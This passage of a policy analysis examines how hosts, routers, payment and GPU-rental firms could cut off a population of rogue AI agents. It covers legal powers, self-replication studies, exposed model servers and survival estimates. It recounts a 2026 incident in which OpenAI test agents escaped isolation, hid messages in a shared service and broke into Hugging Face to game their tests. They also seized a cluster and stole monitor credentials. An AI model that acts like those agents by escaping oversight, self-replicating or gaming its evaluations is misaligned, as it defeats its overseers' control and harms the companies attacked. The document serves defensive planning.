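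Other European laws apply to hosts, but don't clearly cover this situation. The NIS2 Directive lets national authorities give cloud companies and data centres binding instructions about their own cybersecurity. That would help if agents had broken into the host, but might not if they were ordinary customers attacking someone else. The Digital Services Act provides for orders to remove illegal content that a company stores for its users, but hosts usually generate text and then delete it. The EU can also sanction people and organisations responsible for cyberattacks, which makes it illegal to supply them with money or economic resources. All 27 governments have to agree before anyone is sanctioned, so this is unlikely to happen within hours.

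Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would come closer to allowing a cutoff order. As introduced in November 2025, it would extend existing security rules to large data centres and more suppliers of computing services, and let ministers direct regulated companies when a threat to network and information systems endangers national security. Many inference hosts might count as cloud companies, but the rules leave out the smallest firms. It is also unclear whether ministers could direct a host whose own systems were secure. Alex Sobel's proposed amendment would fill part of this gap by covering AI models that run in data centres, but it would only allow shutting down the model or the data centre itself. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would let investigators ask a court to suspend internet addresses used for serious crime, but agents could quickly get new ones.

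China already has rules for cutting off misused AI services, while the other governments would have to improvise. Its 2023 rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through APIs. If a company finds that a customer is using the service illegally, it must warn the customer or restrict, suspend or end the service, and report the matter to the authorities. Officials can also have services from abroad blocked if they break the rules. None of this requires a court's prior approval. China's participation would be valuable because so many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. But the rules protect the public inside mainland China, and it isn't clear that they would require a Chinese company to cut off agents abroad that bought its inference and attacked only foreigners.

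### When a host is in a country that does not act

An American order can reach machines abroad if an American company controls them. A host based in California would have to close an account at its data centre in Finland as well as the one in Texas. The problem is a foreign company that runs its machines abroad and whose government cannot or will not order it to act.

One such host might be enough for the whole population. If each of the 7,290 agents stopped in the earlier example used 28.8 million tokens a day, they would need about 210 billion in total, or about 2% of the traffic OpenRouter reported in August. A medium-sized host with spare equipment could serve most of the agents, and they would need no hardware of their own.

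Formal requests for legal help between countries usually take months. Police forces in many countries run 24-hour contact points for cybercrime, which can get evidence preserved quickly, but they don't oblige anyone to disconnect a customer. Governments that want a cutoff would therefore have to press the companies the host depends on, such as routers, banks and card processors. The companies connecting the host to the internet might also drop it, but that would cut off all its customers, as the Pricewert order did.

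Governments have tried several of these methods on Russian hosting companies that served ransomware gangs. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers. Dutch police then seized 127 of its servers, which they could do because the machines were in Amsterdam. Sanctions alone worked less well against Aeza Group, another Russian host, which the United States sanctioned on 1 July 2025. According to the Treasury, Aeza responded by rebranding and moving its internet addresses to a company registered in Britain. The Treasury did not sanction that company until 19 November.

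## How quickly a cutoff could happen

Even if every company were willing and legally free to refuse the agents, it would take time to organise. A cutoff has six stages:

1. Someone notices the misbehaviour.
2. Investigators establish that the accounts belong to one population.
3. Someone decides to cut it off.
4. The other companies learn which accounts to refuse.
5. They refuse service.
6. Someone confirms that the agents have stopped.

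The total time, from the first misbehaviour to the refusal, determines how much harm the agents do and how far they multiply. The delay is the part of that time when the agents could notice a response, and it determines how many of them escape to their own hardware. A week of investigation that the agents don't notice therefore adds to the total time but not to the delay.

### The Hugging Face incident

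The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, and intended them to work separately and without internet access. But they shared a service that supplied software packages, and some of them worked out how to leave messages for one another there. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how OpenAI marked the tests, so that they could score better.

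METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents joined the message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three investigators, had doubted in 2024 that people could fully shut down such agents. The timeline combines METR's account with OpenAI's technical report, published the same day in August. All times are in UTC.

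| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking the others for a missing file | Nothing |
| Late May | Some reached the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI noticed |
| 27 June | Some probed OpenAI's internal network | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Their activity overloaded the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
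| 8 July | They set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–12 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings |
| 13 July | The remaining agents copied private code | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 19 July | Others gained control of an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI blocked new tests and connected the two incidents |
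| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the related models, then found one it had missed |

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in. In late May, the news did not reach the company's incident response leaders. On 27 June, the staff on call understood that the agents were using the shared service as a message board, but advised that the test could go on. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the service. They closed the weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. Agents reached the internet again about three hours after the first of the new runs that METR examined. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signs should have triggered a faster response.

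Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected the attack, but nobody raised the priority of the warnings or connected them while it was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Much of the attack also took place over a weekend. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, less than 58 hours after agents first extracted secrets from the company's servers.

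By then most of the attackers had stopped. Many, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably ended them, but doesn't know what it was. The lockout came a day and a half later, so it deserves less credit for ending the attack than the dates suggest.

The two companies took another week to find out that they were investigating the same agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them. In the fictional scenario of the exercise that Smith and colleagues ran, officials also waited a week to learn that AI agents were responsible, a delay that now looks realistic.

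OpenAI had advantages that no group of hosts would have. It controlled the agents' models and machines, could read their reasoning, and needed nobody's permission to stop them. Even so, OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July to stop the first tests. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. With an open-weight model, dozens of competing hosting companies would have to reach the same decision, so without preparation they would probably be slower.

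Even this case involved other companies. The agents attacked Hugging Face partly from an application running on Modal, a cloud company, and Hugging Face asked Modal to help lock them out. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that a customer owned the application and had left it open to anyone on the internet. Closing that customer's whole account would have punished someone whose mistake was careless security.

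### Where the time goes

Computers can carry out most of a cutoff quickly, but people take much longer, mainly because they have to understand what is happening and agree on what to do.

| Stage | Time for computers | Time for people, in documented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Seconds or minutes, if a monitor is running | Almost 11 days at OpenAI, from the new message board to the alert |
| Link the accounts | Hours to analyse a large log | A week for OpenAI and Hugging Face |
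| Decide | None, unless the trigger is automatic | Five and a half hours at OpenAI |
| Notify the companies | Seconds or minutes with a shared list | About two days to persuade Visa and Mastercard to drop Backpage |
| Refuse | Seconds for an access key, longer for some stablecoin freezes | Almost none, if staff have already agreed |
| Confirm | Continuous checks for new activity | Ten days at OpenAI, from the first stopped tests to the last model |

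On 19 July an agent created an administrator account at 16:48, and OpenAI's responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning. Deleting the account would have taken only moments, but it took the responders about eight hours to get to that step.

AI can shorten some of the human work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own hardware. Investigators in a coordinated cutoff should set up a similar model in advance, especially if hosts might withdraw the one the investigators normally use.

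The last stage of a cutoff, finding any agents that are still running, is easy to underestimate. OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything involving the family of models by 23 July, but six days later it found another version still running with little traffic. Agents from a different model had also regained administrator access on 19 July by using material that earlier agents had left behind. If a company that owns all the machines can miss a running copy, hosts that see only their own customers would find it much harder to tell when every agent in a population has been shut down.

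### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts after the incident. Staff have 30 minutes from receiving a page to either identify a false alarm or pause the activity. The company aims to notify them within 30 minutes of its monitor finding something worrying, so a case could take an hour and still meet both targets. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

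If the pause rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI would have paused the tests by about 12:33. That is two hours before the agents read the stored secrets and five hours before OpenAI began stopping the tests.

OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in is less certain. The company's monitors did not cover those tests at the time. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A good result on the same incident is therefore weak evidence about the next one. A page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on 27 June.

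Other companies' monitors miss things too. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed attacks, ten times each. It never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught only eight every time.

Hosts could adopt the same rule, but their mistaken pauses would do more harm. OpenAI loses some research time if it pauses its own test by mistake, whereas a host would be stopping a customer's business. If 25 hosts each had one severe false alarm a month, and all of them paused the suspected accounts whenever any one did, they would pause somebody's service about once every 29 hours. A more sensible rule would be for each host to pause its own suspects after 30 minutes and for the group to require a second company's evidence before everyone joined in. However, the first host's pause could warn the agents, so if the evidence pointed to a large population, that host would do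 better to keep watching while it called the others.

### What companies must settle beforehand

A 30-minute decision is possible only if people already know what they are deciding and who is allowed to decide it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that AI companies' safety plans differed on when to escalate, and that governments and companies did not agree on the best warning signs.

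The report recommends a shared definition of loss of control, agreed criteria for detecting it, and escalation procedures that developers rehearse regularly. It also wants containment measures that are rapid and flexible, and warns that they may not work if an AI has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Most of this advice is for governments and AI developers. Applied to a cutoff by hosts, routers and payment companies, it would mean settling at least these points:

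- How much evidence justifies refusing an account, and how much justifies asking every company to refuse it.
- Who at each company can make the decision at three in the morning, and who replaces them if they don't answer.
- How those people reach one another if the agents can read their usual messages.
- Who sets the start time, and what happens if a company isn't ready.
- Who can restore an account.

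The third point is plausible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained working credentials for its internal messaging system, and a company's staff might well use such a system to discuss how to respond. Responders could instead use a separate system with its own logins, or phone people whose voices they know.

Since the incident, OpenAI has been specifying who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart. If these responsibilities were unclear within one company, they are probably also unclear between a router in one country and a host in another.

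Gruetzemacher's advice to authorise each escalation separately makes advance agreement more important, because a response with four steps could need four decisions. The British policy institute Chatham House argues that improvising the whole response would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and that arrangements made in advance would let governments act quickly even without a comprehensive treaty. China has made a start by listing AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics in its national emergency plan of February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but the listing alone does not establish which accounts a host should close.

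### Exercises with companies in the room

Rehearsals would show how long these decisions take. The closest public examples come from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. In June 2024 it held a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices with more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA kept the scenario secret, but that participants explored how governments and companies could share information about threats. In a second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft guide to working together, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

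Microsoft sells inference through its cloud business, so at least one large host has taken part. But CISA's stated goals were to improve information sharing and incident response, not to practise refusing service to the same customers at the same time.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, ran exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI company. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what the models could do. Its *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise of this kind in which participants had to act on ambiguous intelligence and then faced signs of foreign interference.

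None of these sources describes hosts, routers and payment companies rehearsing a cutoff together. In a simple exercise, the organisers could open a few hundred test accounts across the participating companies, reveal one without warning on a Saturday night, and measure how long the companies took to find and close the rest.

### Two time budgets

The documented times allow estimates of how long it might take to cut off the 10,000 agents in the earlier example. Both estimates start at the first alert, because an agreement between companies would do little to help a victim notice an attack sooner.

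| Stage | With prior agreements | Without prior agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Link the accounts | 4 hours (assumed) | 7 days (measured: OpenAI and Hugging Face) |
| Decide | 30 minutes (target: OpenAI's rule) | 5.5 hours (measured: OpenAI) |
| Notify the companies | 5 minutes (documented: Spamhaus's update interval) | 2 days (measured: Visa and Mastercard) |
| Wait for a common start | 1 hour (assumed) | None |
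| Refuse | 1 minute (assumed) | Included above, since each company acts once persuaded |
| **Total time** | **About 5.5 hours** | **About 9 days** |
| **Delay** | **1 minute** | **2 days** |
| Confirm afterwards | 1 day (assumed) | 10 days (measured: OpenAI) |

The second column contains more real measurements, but they come from different events, so their total may not match the time a cutoff would take in one emergency. Nobody was looking for a link between OpenAI and Hugging Face for most of that week. On the other hand, Visa and Mastercard were only two companies responding to a sheriff's threat, and persuading 25 hosts could easily take longer.

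Most of the first column is an untested plan. The four hours for linking the accounts is the most doubtful entry, particularly if hosts have not kept the text of earlier requests. If that stage took two days instead, the total would rise to about 50 hours, but the delay would still be one minute as long as the agents didn't notice the investigation.

Suppose that 50 hosted agents an hour find their own hardware once refusals begin, and that coverage is 81% as before. With prior agreements, about one agent escapes, and 27% of the population survives. Without them, 2,400 escape during the two-day delay. The companies then stop 5,346 of the remaining 6,600 hosted agents, and about 47% of the population survives.

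The total time matters because the agents may be multiplying. If they doubled every two weeks, as in the earlier illustration, the 10,000 agents would become about 10,100 in five and a half hours and about 15,800 in nine days. The slower response would stop a smaller share of a larger population.

### Refusing one by one or all at once

In a staggered cutoff, each company refuses the agents as soon as it is ready. This stops some agents early but warns the others. METR found direct evidence of such a warning in the Hugging Face incident. After the company revoked the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents noticed, and one posted on the message board that a credential no longer worked, though few agents were left by then to read it.

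On 11 July, when the board was busy, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials there 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from its servers, and within about another hour many more agents were joining the attack. A warning about a cutoff could spread just as fast among agents that were in contact with each other. Separate cells would hear less, but each would notice when services refused it.

Another agent received an error that usually means a service is temporarily unavailable, wrongly concluded that the service was probably overloaded, and decided to wait. A router could return the same error to the agents it refused. That might gain some time, but one agent's mistake is weak evidence that others would do the same, and any honest customer the router refused would also be left waiting without an explanation.

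A simultaneous cutoff gives the agents little warning but has to wait for slower companies. If each of 25 hosts had an independent 90% chance of being ready within an hour, there would be about a 7% chance that all of them were ready. With a 99% chance each, it would be about 78%. The organisers should fix a start time and go ahead even if a few small hosts aren't ready. They should wait longer for the main routers and for any host with enough spare capacity to take in most of the agents that the others refuse.

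Waiting also lets the agents continue doing harm. One more day of preparation would allow the 9,000 hosted agents another 9,000 agent-days of activity. If the extra day kept 2,400 of them from escaping, it would prevent that much activity in just under four days, because the escaped agents would otherwise have kept running. This assumes that every agent-day is equally harmful. If the agents were about to disable a hospital's systems, the companies should refuse them immediately, even if the rest of the population found out.

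## How many agents would already be self-hosting

A fast cutoff helps only against agents that still buy inference when it begins, and nobody has counted the agents that run their own models instead. A host can list its customers, but no one keeps a register of the models running on rented servers, office computers and hijacked machines.

The self-hosted share could be almost anything, and it depends heavily on how the population started. Almost none of the agents are self-hosted if they escaped last week from a small company and still use its access keys, while all of them are if they spread as a worm that carries its own model. For populations in between, the cost of hardware, the agents' skill at setting it up, and the supply of badly protected machines put rough limits on the share.

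### What the hardware costs

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. A common type of server has eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes, so the model fits with about 140 gigabytes left for working memory.

The best open-weight models of late 2026 are too big for such a server. The library page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home. The model uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different ones. An agent would therefore need three of these servers,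 or one whose newer GPUs have more memory.

Rental prices are easier to find for small numbers of GPUs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $1 to $2 an hour for one A100, an older Nvidia GPU, and $5 to $8 an hour for two of the faster H100s. At the same rate per GPU, a server with eight H100s would cost $20 to $32 an hour.

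| Model | Size of the weights | GPUs needed | Approximate rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,400 GB at 4 bits | 24 H100s | $60–96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 893 GB as released | 16 H100s | $40–64 |
| A model with one trillion parameters | 500 GB at 4 bits | 8 H100s | $20–32 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB as tested | 2 H100s | $5–8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 14 GB at 4 bits | 1 A100 | $1–2 |

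The first two rows assume that agents rent whole servers. Splitting a model between servers also requires a fast connection. Participants in the 2024 forum exchange estimated that an ordinary data centre link of one gigabyte a second would probably be barely enough.

Several agents can share a server, and working memory limits how many. The server keeps each agent's log in memory in a processed form so that it doesn't have to reread the whole log at every step. If the trillion-parameter model's software needs 40 of the spare 140 gigabytes, and a log of 20,000 tokens takes up 1 to 2 gigabytes, the server has room for 50 to 100 agents. These memory figures are assumptions, and they vary a lot between models.

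An agent with a server to itself would pay $480 to $768 a day in rent, but sharing the server brings that down to roughly $5 to $15 per agent. The agent in the earlier payment example spent $5.76 a day on a cheap hosted model and $57.60 on an expensive one, so self-hosting need not cost more than buying inference. Self-hosting agents therefore have a strong reason to share, but then closing one rental account can stop 50 to 100 of them.

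A population's funds only loosely limit the share of its agents that it could host itself. A month of cheap inference for 9,000 hosted agents would cost $1.6 million. The same sum would rent 69 to 111 servers for a month, enough for roughly 3,500 to 11,000 self-hosted agents. A population with a large stolen fund could therefore host most or all of its members, while one that earned a few dollars a day could host hardly any.

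### Whether agents can set up copies of themselves

An agent also has to open an account with a rental company, pay, install the model and keep the server running. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes results from 11 tests of such skills, including passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

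The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The UK AI Security Institute ran the tests in a closed environment, using simulated payment and cloud companies where it could. It tested the steps separately, which can overstate an agent's chance of completing all of them. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time, unless it could retry.

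The institute thought models at the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen none try to copy itself spontaneously. But the newest models it covered date from October 2025, and later tests have combined the steps.

Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade told agents to break into a server, install a working copy of a model there and start it. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests.

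| Model controlling the agent | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 81% |

The closed models installed a copy of an open-weight model, since they have no access to their own weights. The rates also exclude attempts in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 times, so it succeeded in only 7% of all attempts. Refusals offer little lasting protection with open-weight models, because anyone can train the models to stop refusing.

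In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine, and the three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. But the targets were easy because each had a suitable GPU, one simple weakness and no further defences, and the agent had the location of the weakness. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

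According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, other experts expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights around a company's monitored network would look suspicious. This objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for a 27-billion-parameter model, which can be smaller than some video games. Agents in the Palisade tests also sometimes downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, as thousands of honest developers do every day. An agent that rents a server openly doesn't have to hide the download.

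Some researchers have built agents that never need a hosting provider. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released a worm on a test network of Linux, Windows and smaller internet-connected devices. The worm ran open-weight models on the machines it had captured and used those models to plan attacks on other machines. Its operator paid nothing for each new infection. Guan and colleagues point out that refusing service would not stop such a worm, because it uses no commercial AI platform.

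Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) looks at cheaper devices, such as off-brand television boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps of self-replication separately but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2 (a larger open-weight model from China) and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests left out some security steps.

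Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Agents that spread this way might appear soon afterwards. Their numbers would probably grow slowly, with a doubling time of days.

These tests show that the agents can self-host, at least under easy conditions, but they don't measure how many agents would do it. Many might never try, because buying inference is simpler.

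### What agents lose with a smaller model

An agent that leaves a commercial host may have to accept a weaker model, though the best open-weight models are close to the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 24 GPUs, which few agents could afford.

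The Palisade results give some idea of how much capability agents would lose by using a model that runs on one GPU. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.6. The gap may be wider on harder tasks, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time, compared with about 22% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time.

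A newer model can outperform a larger one, though. Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is slightly older and more than four times as large. Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model went from no successes to 13% between one version and the next. An agent that can barely manage on a small model today will probably do better on next year's, using the same hardware.

The surviving share includes weakened agents, so it doesn't measure this loss. If 2,800 agents survived a cutoff but most had to use a much smaller model, they might be unable to carry out the attacks that led companies to act. They could still send spam, keep stolen passwords and wait for a better model.

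### Servers that strangers have left open

Some agents could use models that other people are already running. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models at home or at work, accepts requests only from the same computer by default. Users can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting, and many do so without requiring a password.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day search with the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 of these servers in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% were in China. An agent that used one would pay nothing, and no inference host could cut it off.

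The total overstates the capacity available at any one time. More than a third of the servers appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. SentinelLABS identified roughly 5,000 that were capable and dependable, with an average uptime of 87%. If each served one agent, about 4,350 agents could run at any moment, almost half of the 9,000 hosted agents in the earlier example.

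However, most of the open servers run small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Zhou and Freeman still saw frequent mistakes at 30 billion. Only about 48% of the servers accepted the tool instructions that agents depend on. Owners might also notice that their computers had slowed down, and could shut the agents out by changing the setting back.

The search covered only one program, so the real number of open servers is higher. It also counted every server that agents could use, whether or not any were running on it. The results are best read as an estimate of spare capacity outside the commercial market. That capacity is large enough to keep thousands of weak agents running, but it is of little use to agents that need a leading model.

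Closing these servers would be slow. Many are on home internet connections, where no hosting company can switch them off, and SentinelLABS could not tell what type of network 16% to 19% of them were on.

### How many agents would survive

The earlier formula for the surviving share used the number of agents self-hosting when refusals begin. That number includes agents that move during the delay, so it helps to separate them from those that were self-hosting all along. Let

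- *s* be the self-hosted share at the start of the delay,
- *c* be coverage,
- *m* be the share of the remaining hosted agents that move to their own hardware each hour, and
- *T* be the delay in hours.

At the start, 1 − *s* of the population is hosted. If the agents move at a steady rate, a fraction e^(−*mT*) of those are still hosted after *T* hours, where e is about 2.718. The cutoff stops a share *c* of them, so

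surviving share = 1 − *c*(1 − *s*)e^(−*mT*).

Suppose 10% of the agents are self-hosted at the start, 1% of the hosted agents move to self-hosting each hour, and a cutoff covers 80% of those still hosted. About 29% of all the agents would survive a cutoff made after one hour, 43% after 24 hours and 87% after a week. The table also gives results for two other starting percentages.

| Self-hosted at the start | No delay | 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 week |
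|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 22% | 38% | 85% |
| 10% | 28% | 29% | 43% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 69% | 93% |

In the middle row, 28% of agents survive even an instant cutoff. In a population of 10,000, those are the 1,000 that were already self-hosted and 1,800 hosted ones that the companies missed. If companies can already act within an hour, eliminating that delay would cut the surviving share by less than one percentage point, while raising coverage from 80% to 90% would cut it by about nine.

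Under the two time budgets for a cutoff, a one-minute delay would leave about 28% of this population running, and a two-day delay would leave about 55%.

How fast agents would move is the most uncertain of the four inputs. At 1% an hour, 90 agents would leave in the first hour, needing only one or two servers. By the end of the first day, about 1,900 would have left, and they would need 20 to 40 servers at a total rent of roughly $400 to $1,250 an hour. A population with money could afford that, and one that had rented servers in advance could move much faster. At 10% an hour, 93% would survive a one-day delay, compared with 30% at 0.1% an hour.

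The formula also assumes that agents start arriving on their own hardware immediately. Downloading 500 gigabytes takes over eight minutes at one gigabyte a second and well over an hour at a tenth of that speed, and the Palisade agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for each copy. Unless the agents had prepared, almost none of them would escape during a delay of a few minutes.

### Replacing the assumptions with measurements

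All four inputs are assumptions, but investigators could measure each of them, at least roughly.

Investigators could use captured agents to estimate the self-hosted share. The program that runs an agent contains the address it sends requests to, so an investigator with a copy can see whether it uses a host. If 10 of 100 randomly captured agents used their own hardware, the share in the population would probably be between 5% and 18%. But the sample probably wouldn't be random. Hosted agents leave records at companies, so investigators would tend to find more of them and underestimate the self-hosted share.

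Reports from victims could provide a check on coverage. If victims identified 500 hosted agents, and participating companies had already flagged 400 of them and could refuse them service, coverage would be about 80%. Before any emergency, companies could get a first estimate of coverage, and measure the delay, from an exercise in which organisers hide test accounts among the companies' customers.

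To estimate how fast agents would move to self-hosting, researchers could run a few hundred in a closed environment, tell them that their access to inference was about to end, and give them access to simulated rental companies. They could then count how many set up their own model, and how quickly. Existing tests mostly measure whether agents can copy themselves when told to. This test would also measure how many choose to without being told, which matters just as much for the formula.

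### How quickly the population could return

If 29% of the agents survive, the population has to double about 1.8 times to regain its old size. With the two-week doubling time assumed earlier, this takes about 25 days. With a four-day doubling time, which would fit Zhou and Freeman's estimate for small devices, it would take about a week.

The agents might not need to make new copies, because the stopped ones would still have their goals and logs. A surviving agent with a server could offer inference to the others, which could resume where they left off once someone changed the address in their settings. After an instant cutoff of the 10,000 agents, restarting all 7,200 stopped ones would mean renting 72 to 144 servers, for roughly $35,000 to $110,000 a day in total. That is a lot of money for agents that have just lost their accounts, unless they have stolen millions.

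Botnets have also returned after takedowns, even when police did more than disconnect them. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over hundreds of servers belonging to Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. In April, the police used that control to remove Emotet from the infected computers, but it returned in November.

Emotet returned with the help of another botnet, TrickBot, which began installing it on computers TrickBot had already infected. Microsoft and its partners had tried to break up TrickBot in October 2020 and reported disabling 94% of its most important servers. The remaining 6% and the people running them were enough for TrickBot to recover and later revive Emotet.

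The ten months that Emotet was down were a useful gain, and much longer than the four months spam took to recover after McColo went offline. But a coordinated cutoff would do less than the police did, because it wouldn't remove anything from the computers where the agents' programs run. Agents could also rebuild more easily, because their model would still be available to download. However, they would have to get past hosts that were now looking for them, or pay for GPUs, whereas Emotet's operators could buy servers wherever they liked when they returned.

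### A second stage against GPU rental companies

Companies could make that harder by extending the cutoff to firms that rent out GPUs. Suppose 70% of the self-hosted agents use rented hardware, and participating rental companies identify and refuse 60% of those. This second stage would then stop 42% of the self-hosted agents.

| Delay | Surviving share, hosts only | Surviving share, hosts and rental companies |
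|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 24% |
| 24 hours | 43% | 31% |
| 1 week | 87% | 52% |

The second stage helps most when the first is late, because more of the agents have moved to rented hardware by then. If the first stage is a day late, the second would bring the surviving share almost down to what it would have been if hosts had cut the agents off instantly. The second stage would also slow the population's return, an effect the table doesn't include.

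Rental companies know less than hosts about what their customers are doing. They see the account, the payment, how much data moves in and out, and how hard the GPUs are working, but they don't normally see the requests. A server that downloads an open-weight model and runs it day and night looks much the same whether it belongs to an agent or a start-up. Air and colleagues list large data transfers and unusual GPU use among the possible signs of an agent copying itself, but acknowledge that both are routine in the industry.

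The best clues would probably come from the first stage. If a card that paid for barred accounts at a router also pays for a GPU server, the rental company has a good reason to look more closely. Rental companies could also look for new customers who arrived in the hours after the cutoff and immediately installed the same model, since agents that lost their hosts would need hardware at once. But honest customers barred by mistake might do the same, because renting a server is the obvious way to get their business running again.

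A mistaken refusal by a server rental company could do more damage than one by a host, because a customer who loses a rented server may lose weeks of data, while one who loses access to inference can resume later. Rental companies could instead disconnect a suspected server from the internet and keep its disks. That would stop the agents from using it, let an innocent customer recover everything, and preserve the agents' logs for investigators.

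Some rental companies, especially those that don't check identities, would probably not join a cutoff. Agents would also keep any GPUs they had bought, hijacked or found open on the internet. To stop agents running on these GPUs, someone would have to contact the owners or internet providers one by one, or fix the weaknesses that let the agents in. Zhou and Freeman recommend making devices harder to capture, but they also advise preparing "to deal with a world where they are here to stay" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).
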